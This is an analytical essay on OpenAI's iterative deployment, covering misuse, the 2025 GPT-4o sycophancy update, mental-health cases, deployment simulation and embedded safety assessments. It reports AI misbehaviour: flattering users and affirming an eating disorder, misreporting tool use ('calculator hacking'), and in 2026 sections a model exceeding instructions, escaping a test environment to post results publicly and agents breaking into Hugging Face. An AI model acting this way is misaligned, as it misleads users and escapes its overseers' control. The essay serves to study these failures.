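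OpenAI responds to misuse by closing accounts, sharing information with other companies and authorities, and using what it finds to improve its detection systems and the behaviour of its models. These measures do less against attackers who have other tools. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, from which OpenAI inferred that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help. The reports described a much larger programme with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on local computers. No test before release could have found those reports. But OpenAI learned of the programme only because the user edited them with ChatGPT, and it cannot see operations whose staff are more careful.

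Journalists can verify the public side of a case, such as an article under a false name, but they cannot see the prompts. The evidence on fraud is even weaker. OpenAI estimated that the dating scam had hundreds of targets and took in thousands of dollars a day, but it based those figures on what the scammers typed. The company has also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. That ratio is an upper estimate and compares numbers of uses, so it does not show whether ChatGPT prevents more losses than it helps to cause.

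OpenAI also has a stake in some of the cases it selects. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns. One attacked the building of data centres, which AI companies need, and the other had links to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had exposed their data. Neither campaign gained much of an audience. OpenAI acknowledged that the American debate about data centres was legitimate, but it still devoted a separate report to two minor operations against its own industry.

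### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's most thoroughly documented failure involved ordinary users. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of honest and useful answers. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

The model praised poor ideas, validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

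The cause was how OpenAI trained the update. After a model's initial training, the company fine-tunes it on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. If many users with weak business plans vote for praise more often than for frank criticism, training on their votes will make the model more likely to praise weak plans.

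OpenAI also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users receive the new version and the company compares their responses with those of other users. Roth reports in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed "slightly off". OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could check their impressions, and it chose to rely on the favourable results instead. It later called this the wrong decision.

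By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, within three days of releasing the update, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's first public explanation was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found this "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer account of 2 May, comparing it to a good engineering report on a system failure. In it, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, add evaluations for sycophancy, and let some users volunteer to try updates early. It also promised to announce even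 updates it considered minor, since it had expected this one to be fairly subtle.

The general danger of sycophancy was already known. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) had shown that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and that training on their preferences can encourage the behaviour. OpenAI's rules for its models prohibited sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI said that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy in this update. The *New York Times*, however, reported in November 2025 that staff responsible for the model's behaviour had found it too eager to validate users. On either account, OpenAI learned less about language models from this release than about its launch process, which had let users' approval outweigh experts' doubts.

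The episode is awkward for iterative deployment, which depends on learning from users, because user feedback helped cause the fault and the A/B tests then failed to reveal it. Complaints from a much larger public revealed it within days, and OpenAI could reverse the change because the model ran on its own computers.

Withdrawing the update did not solve the wider problem. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* cites *Rolling Stone* accounts of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and notes that the pattern began before April.

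### Users in distress

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. Its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o had already described testers who addressed the model as if they had formed a bond with it, and had called for more study of emotional reliance. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with about 1,000 participants. Those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, although this correlation could not show which came first.

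In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety testing. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued in court that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

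Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four over suicides and three from people who said ChatGPT had caused or worsened delusions and other psychological harm. In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his paranoia. Allegations in a lawsuit are not findings, and a transcript of what a model wrote does not prove that it caused a death. But these cases gave outsiders a rare view of long private conversations, which OpenAI's publications had not provided.

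OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken over a long conversation. The company had trained ChatGPT to respond to talk of self-harm by acknowledging the user's feelings and pointing them to help. If a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else, human reviewers read the conversation and can alert the police to an imminent threat, according to Gizmodo.

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how often such conversations occur. The percentages are shares of users active in a given week and of all messages. The last column multiplies the share of users by the roughly 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

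| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method could alter the results considerably. If a program wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those errors alone would produce a figure of 0.1%, two-thirds of the estimate for suicidal planning.

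The figures also cannot show whether ChatGPT makes people's mental health worse. Many people have suicidal thoughts without ever using a chatbot, and some may turn to ChatGPT because they are already in trouble. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and do not use it, or follow users over time. Steven Adler, who had helped write the 2022 lessons and had since left OpenAI, objected in the *New York Times* that the company had given no earlier figures for comparison. He urged it to report such data regularly so that the public could judge whether the problem was shrinking.

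OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental-health clinicians and used their advice to retrain ChatGPT's default model. In its own test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of acceptable answers rose from 77% with the August version of GPT-5 to 91% with the October version. The company also added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI had already identified emotional reliance as a concern in its 2024 system card.

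Protections designed for teenagers came late as well. OpenAI's terms had long allowed people to use ChatGPT from age 13, but parental controls arrived in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch and a month after the Raine lawsuit. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off some features. OpenAI can also notify them if it detects signs that the teenager is in acute distress. In January 2026 the company began estimating users' ages from their behaviour and applying stricter rules to those who seemed to be under 18. Adults mistaken for teenagers can prove their age to remove the restrictions.

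## Could internal and limited testing teach the same lessons as public release?

Internal and limited testing could teach OpenAI many of the lessons it has learned from public release, while exposing fewer people to the failures. The main advantage of public release is volume, because some faults are so rare that they appear only in a very large number of ordinary conversations. OpenAI can now forecast some faults before a release, but it uses conversations from earlier releases to do so.

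The table compares the four ways a developer can learn how a model behaves.

| Source of knowledge | What it detects best | How fast | Main risk | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory evaluation | Dangers that testers can name and stage | Before anyone uses the model, but each new danger needs a new test | Low while containment holds | Yes |
| Internal deployment | Failures during long, real tasks | As soon as staff start work with it | Damage to the developer's systems, or to outsiders if containment fails | Yes, at once |
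| Limited outside access | Blind spots of the developer's own staff | Days to months, depending on the agreement | Leaks, and tests that stray beyond their limits | Yes, if the model stays on the developer's computers |
| Public release | Rare faults in everyday use, and uses nobody expected | Days for common faults, years for some social effects | Harm to many people | Yes with an API, no with published weights |

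### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a model gives a harmful answer in one conversation per million, at random, the chance that *n* test conversations contain no such answer is (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about three million, so a developer needs about that many test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A private beta in which 10,000 people hold ten conversations each has a chance of just under 10% of producing it.

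A billion public conversations would contain about a thousand cases. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so even one conversation per user per week would add up to a billion in about nine days.

The calculation assumes that somebody recognises the failure, and even an accurate classifier could produce so many false alarms that a thousand real cases would be hard to find. More usage also doesn't help if the developer measures the wrong thing. The flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025 was common enough to appear in a small trial, but OpenAI's A/B tests mainly showed that users liked it.

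A developer also doesn't need to release a model to the whole public to discover the failure. A release a hundredth of the size, with ten million conversations, would contain about ten cases, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly 1 in 22,000. Ten people would be affected instead of a thousand. The other 990 cases would help the developer measure the fault and check its repairs, but it wouldn't need them to discover the fault.

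Public release works best for finding faults that show up within one conversation, do limited damage and occur more or less at random. It is less suited to detecting slow social effects. If daily chatbot use made people lonelier over a year, no single conversation would show it, and even a billion conversations would include no comparison group. A randomized trial could test for the effect with far fewer participants, but such trials become harder to run once almost everyone has access.

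Attackers search for failures deliberately. Someone who finds a prompt that works can repeat it and share it, so a one-in-a-million failure may become routine within days. A skilled red teamer also searches deliberately, and may find in an afternoon a weakness that millions of ordinary conversations would miss. The public includes more attackers, with more ideas, than any test team, but the most capable of them have strong reasons to hide their success.

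For the gravest harms, such as help in making a biological weapon, even the first of the thousand cases could be catastrophic. The developer could then cut off access but could not take back the instructions. It therefore has to look for these failures before release, and it has to test carefully. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that deliberately inducing many severe failures may also be dangerous during an evaluation.

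### Forecasting from small tests

A developer can get more out of a small test by asking each question many times. A question that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks safe to a tester who asks it once, but it will sometimes get an answer when thousands of people ask it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability of such a failure, *p*, for each question in a test set and converted it into a score, −log(−log *p*). The highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to estimate how risky the worst question in a much larger set would be.

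Researchers used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is imprecise, but it can still help a developer tell whether to expect one failure or a thousand. The method assumes that later questions resemble the test questions, and the misuse experiments covered only attackers who do not adapt.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead made unsafe versions of a model, which give harmful answers more often, and corrected for the difference mathematically. This lets them estimate the original model's failure rate on a given prompt from fewer samples. Neither technique can make up for kinds of input missing from the tests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* points out that if a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals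 little about its behaviour on rare ones, nobody can forecast the second from the first.

### Deployment Simulation

OpenAI's answer to the problem of unrealistic tests is to reuse real conversations. It introduced the method, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026 in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The research paper behind it, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sets out five steps:

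1. OpenAI samples recent conversations with a released model, strips out identifying details and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Another model grades the replies for each known kind, such as inventing facts or encouraging emotional dependence. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
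5. If OpenAI releases the model, it grades real conversations in the same way and compares the two rates.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI says the forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 bad replies per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or just under 7. The paper's individual results for GPT-5.4 give about the same median.

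The simulation was particularly good at predicting large changes. It got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of some kind of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got 7 right.

Simulated conversations are also hard for the model to distinguish from real ones. When asked to tell tests from genuine use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all traditional evaluations. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with the public.

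Some forecasts were badly wrong. OpenAI calls it "calculator hacking" when a model does sums with its browser tool while pretending to search the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real ChatGPT, which engineers can reduce. The simulation also underestimated how often the model would encourage emotional reliance, predicting 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies against an actual 32.1, even though OpenAI was already watching for this harm.

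Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. It did better mainly where rates had changed a lot, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about. OpenAI registered predictions before it released GPT-5.4, but the test was not a pure forecast because OpenAI then improved the simulation and revised the predictions in April, after the release but before the researchers looked at the real results. Its forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

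OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A sample of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million. The simulation also covers one reply at a time, so it cannot show how a user and a model influence each other over weeks.

The method needs data from an earlier release, but that data doesn't have to come from the developer. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who had received free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for sharing their chats. The average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44 times, but the results were still informative. An outside auditor could therefore run a rough version without OpenAI's private data.

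This weakens the case for releasing every new model in order to learn about it. OpenAI needed a public release to learn what people would say to a chatbot. Now that it has those conversations, it can estimate many of the next model's common faults before anyone outside the company uses it. A release can still reveal rare faults, as well as new uses that people try once they find that the model is more capable. Old conversations cannot show those new uses, and they will be least informative about them when a model can do something its predecessors could not.

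For coding, Williams and colleagues did not need data from the public. They used about 120,000 trajectories, or records of a model's successive actions, from OpenAI employees' work with its coding agent. An unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so another model simulated the responses of files, programs and websites. The simulation was hard to detect when that model could draw on the original code and records of past responses. A model asked to pick the real trajectory from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the code and records, the figure was 11.6%.

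### What internal use revealed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that when its staff began using a model that could work by itself for very long periods, the model took actions they had not authorised. In one case it published results on a public website although its instructions restricted them to an internal channel. The model's persistence led to these actions, and the same trait had recently helped an internal model of this kind disprove the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI's evaluations before deployment had not captured the unauthorised behaviour, partly because they suited models that work for shorter periods.

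OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also built a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions rather than each one separately, and can stop the work and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited internal access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published its account.

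OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode is good evidence that real use exposes failures that a fixed set of tests will miss. But every user was an OpenAI employee, and the company could find the problem, stop and start again without any customers, so the episode is not evidence for public release. If anything, it shows that a developer can learn a lot before involving the public.

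Staff are a narrow sample, though. Employees' use of a model can show how it behaves on demanding technical work, but it probably would not have revealed the medical spam that GPT-3's customers produced or how some teenagers came to confide in ChatGPT. The evidence from July also comes from OpenAI itself, which selected the examples and gave no count of incidents.

Internal use can also hurt outsiders. That month, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yet the company's formal risk process still focuses on releases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the process to models deployed externally, and only "in some cases" to internal ones, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

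### What outside assessors can see

Outside testers can challenge a developer's assumptions without a public launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against "blind spots" as one reason to invite them. Until recently, outside testers mostly tested a nearly finished model through an API. In June 2026, OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as a version without the usual safeguards and access to the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published (METR, 2026).

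Outside testing also has risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in cybersecurity tests run by two outside partners. These tests sometimes use lowered safeguards to measure what a model can do, so a setup mistake can be more serious than it would be with the public version.

Testing only the finished model is also too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can do serious damage inside a company long before release, and that much depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. METR had already begun to address this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which developers shared their most capable internal models on a schedule unconnected to public releases.

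Embedded assessment goes further by having outsiders work inside the company, with access to its systems, documents and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early examples. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. The investigators could not query the model involved, and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

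Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the organisations' announcements and on the passages from OpenAI's that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
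| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internal workings; its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Samples of that run's transcripts, monitoring records and saved versions of the model |
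| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests |

These assessors could discover things that public use would never reveal, such as whether training rewarded a model for undermining its overseers. But they are not studying how the public uses ChatGPT, so their findings can replace only part of what OpenAI learns from a release.

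Their access falls well short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but considered Altman's promise unmet.

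Charnock and colleagues recommended continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months and the same access for assessors as employees who do similar work. OpenAI's own principles, set out in September, included time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

The terms also limit what the public will learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may explain publicly how such conditions limited its work. Transluce may report which requests for access OpenAI refused, but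 it cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Those results will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

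## Does releasing models early prevent sudden jumps in capability?

Early release keeps the public from falling years behind what a lab can do in private, but it doesn't control how fast the lab advances. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it, and had convincing results from reasoning models more than a year before outsiders could use one. Early release may also speed up development, leaving people with smaller jumps to adapt to but less time overall.

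### What "overhang" means

OpenAI and its critics use "overhang" for three things. Unreleased capability is what a developer's private models can do that its public ones can't. Unused capability is what released models can do that most people don't use them for. Spare computing power, or a compute overhang, is hardware that developers could use for a new method as soon as someone invents it. If developers already own millions of suitable chips when a better training method appears, they can scale it up within months, and capability jumps. If the world has only a few thousand, they have to wait for factories to make more before they can get much out of the method.

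Releasing a stronger model can widen the gap between what people could do with AI and what they do with it, because many don't use what the new model offers. OpenAI made this point in *Ending the Capability Overhang*, a January 2026 policy paper for governments, writing that the gap grows as models move from simple chat to tasks with many steps. It compared how much reasoning ChatGPT did for different people on the same $20-a-month plan. Power users, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as much as the typical subscriber, and the average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much. Among people who used the business version every month, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never tried reasoning.

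OpenAI acknowledged that this measure is imperfect because it doesn't capture the limits of what the models can do. Someone who asks for seven times as much reasoning also doesn't necessarily get seven times the value.

The paper's remedies included school programmes, skills certificates, help for start-ups and partnerships on health and cybersecurity. OpenAI did not propose releasing stronger models sooner. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, also raised the subject after the Davos summit that month, Fortune (2026) reported. In February, Altman told a Cisco conference that the gap had never been wider, according to Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman on the Biggest Capability Overhang in AI History* (2026). In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, Simo, another OpenAI executive, treated the gap as a problem that better products would solve. Evans was more sceptical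 in *How will OpenAI compete?*, arguing that a tool has not transformed people's lives if they open it only once or twice a week and have no everyday use for it.

By 2026, OpenAI mostly used the word "overhang" to argue for wider adoption, whereas the claim that early release prevents sudden jumps concerns unreleased capability and spare computing power.

### The case for starting early

Altman made the argument about spare computing power in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. He wrote that AGI could arrive soon or late, followed by a slow or fast takeoff, and that he and many of his colleagues thought an early start and a slow takeoff were the safest combination. An early start would make it easier for developers to coordinate, and would probably lead to "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang", as quoted in Lovely's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s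 Safety Strategy*.

If AGI first becomes possible when the largest computers can barely run it, developers can improve it only as fast as they can get more hardware. If the same breakthrough comes ten years later, when chips are cheaper and more plentiful, they can run many copies of the system and enlarge it almost at once. Another argument is that a long wait would make coordination harder, because it would give more companies and governments time to join the handful of companies that could train the leading models in 2023.

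This doesn't make an early AGI desirable in itself. If takeoff were equally slow either way, a later start would give people just as much time during it and more time beforehand. Altman's argument therefore works only if waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely and a month with nearly human-level systems is more useful than a month before they exist. The second condition is plausible, since researchers can experiment on real systems and legislators tend to act on technology they can see. But a company can control when takeoff starts more easily than how fast it happens. If AI eventually learns to improve itself without much extra hardware, an early start only brings that moment forward.

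In the same document, OpenAI suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. Altman's plan was therefore to start early and possibly slow down later.

### Smaller steps, less time

Suppose a laboratory's models improve by one unit of capability a month. If it releases a model every three months, each will be 3 units stronger than the last, compared with 24 units if it releases one every two years.

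Now suppose that early releases attract investment, and capability grows by 1.5 units a month. The quarterly step becomes 4.5 units, which is still far less than 24. But the laboratory reaches level 60 after 40 months instead of 60, and the public sees 13 releases instead of 20. The laboratory could bring the steps back down to 3 units by releasing every two months, but people would then have two months instead of three to adjust to each model. Early releases may therefore make each step smaller but leave people less total time to adapt. The 50% increase is only an assumption, and people disagree about how much ChatGPT's release accelerated investment.

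Altman's argument about spare computing power can change the result. If the dangerous stretch runs from level 40 to level 60, the laboratory growing at 1.5 units a month takes a little over 13 months to cross it. A laboratory growing at one unit a month reaches level 40 after 40 months. If cheap chips have piled up by then, it might advance by 4 units a month and cross the stretch in five months, reaching level 60 in month 45. The early start would bring level 60 five months sooner but add about eight months to the time spent in the dangerous stretch.

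Without that surge, the slower laboratory would spend 20 months on the dangerous stretch, and starting early would leave less time both before and during it. In this example, Altman is right only if growth after the wait would exceed 1.5 units a month, which nobody can measure in advance.

The example also assumes that growth is steady. If the rate of growth doubles, a laboratory with a fixed release schedule takes steps twice as large. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that he strongly expected the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive their own development. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour.

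Such acceleration is compatible with "continuous" progress in one sense. The safety plan in *Core Assumptions About AGI Development* assumes that capability won't jump as long as computing power and research effort grow smoothly. But if AI multiplies research effort, progress can be smooth in this sense and still leave people very little calendar time to react. A release schedule helps people adapt only if progress is also gradual in calendar time. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, complains in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* that OpenAI never made clear what it meant by continuous.

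### How long OpenAI kept capabilities private

The table compares when OpenAI had a capability with when the public could use it. Some of the starting points are finished models, and others are promising research results, which are much further from release.

| Capability | What OpenAI had | Public access | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | A trained model, around August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
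| Reasoning models | First convincing results, mid-2023 | September 2024 | About 14 months |
| Model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture | A result it announced around May 2026 | Limited to OpenAI's staff on 20 July 2026 | At least 2 months |

OpenAI already had GPT-4 when it launched ChatGPT on the weaker GPT-3.5, so many people thought the chatbot was the state of the art when it was a generation behind. Holding GPT-4 back for further work made progress smoother in one respect, because the public saw the weaker model first. But GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, which gave the public less time between the two models than OpenAI had already had with GPT-4 before ChatGPT launched.

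The gap for reasoning models was about twice as long. In mid-2023, a research project called RLSlow gave OpenAI confidence that it could scale up the training of models that form their own chains of thought. Pachocki recalls that he and a colleague stayed at the office that night, trying to absorb that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetimes, and "wondering how to alert people". The public got its first such model, o1-preview, about 14 months later. OpenAI needed part of that time to turn a research result into a usable model, so earlier release could not have removed the whole gap. But people outside the company most needed to know about this kind of advance.

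In its January 2026 paper, OpenAI cited METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI can perform doubles about every seven months. At that rate, task length would have doubled during GPT-4's delay and quadrupled during the delay for reasoning models. This conversion is rough, because an average trend cannot show how much a particular model could do.

Progress continued quickly after release. OpenAI went from o1-preview to o3 in seven months, and Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had reasoning models within a few months. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, explained in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that a new technique often comes with an overhang of computing power, data and possible efficiency gains. The first reasoning models had used little of that overhang. OpenAI's earlier releases had not prevented it, because nobody could use it up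 before the technique existed.

A shortage of hardware can also keep models private. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025, the month GPT-5 came out, Altman said OpenAI had better models but lacked the capacity to offer them. A change in release policy alone could not have closed that gap between OpenAI's private and public models.

OpenAI released models more often in 2026, but capability also rose quickly. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, dated 5 March 2026, describes the model as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical threshold on 3 September. Other releases came in between, so the public did not face the jump all at once, but the two levels were only six months apart.

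### Publishing results without the model

A developer can announce a capability before releasing it, as OpenAI did with the Erdős result. Mathematicians, rivals and governments learned from the announcement that a general-purpose model could do original research, which narrowed the gap between OpenAI's knowledge and everyone else's. But outsiders could not test how often the model failed, find their own uses for it or look for ways to abuse it. They also got a one-sided picture, because OpenAI announced the proof around May and described the model's unauthorised actions only in July.

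One of those actions showed that a model's results can spread without the model itself. OpenAI had tested the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to lower the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes a model's weights. It then broke out of its closed test environment and, against its instructions, submitted the method to the contest's public page. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cited the method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

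OpenAI's idea of releasing what an AI has developed instead of the AI itself works best when the benefit lies in a finished product that others can check and use. People can use a proof or a training trick even if they can't run the model that found it. Publishing results does much less to prepare them for a model that can break into computers. A hospital that reads about such a model still needs a list of the flaws in its own systems, or access to a tool that can find them.

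In November 2026, OpenAI tried another kind of disclosure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the log-perplexity of OpenAI's private models and proposed the metric as a basis for common safety standards. Log-perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it did not see in training, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on a dataset of its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

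Scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at around 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). One unreleased model had already reached 0.732, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). That put OpenAI nearly halfway from the score where the mathematical breakthroughs began to the range where Pachocki expected the next major change.

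That is a much more specific warning than anything the public got about reasoning models in 2023, but it still gives outsiders only a rough idea of what is coming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. The metric also leaves out what models gain from later training and from reasoning. Mowshowitz notes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more useful. It then improved greatly by GPT-6.2, with a further gap to the next internal model. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of this curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but could not rule it out.

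Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures also gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged shared safety measures more urgent.

### OpenAI's own demand for chips

In February 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion for making more AI chips. Lovely objected that this contradicted Altman's argument from a year earlier. If scarce hardware keeps takeoff slow, a huge increase in the supply of chips removes that limit. Lovely did not expect Altman to raise $7 trillion, but noted that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment.

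Altman answered critics of his ambitions by saying they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks predicting failure (Daniel, 2024, *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*). His answer did not address the contradiction, but there are better replies.

One is that if developers keep their chips in constant use, training stronger models as each new batch arrives, capability rises with the supply and no unused stock builds up. This would make a sudden jump less likely, but the overall pace would still increase, as if from one unit a month to 1.5 in the earlier example.

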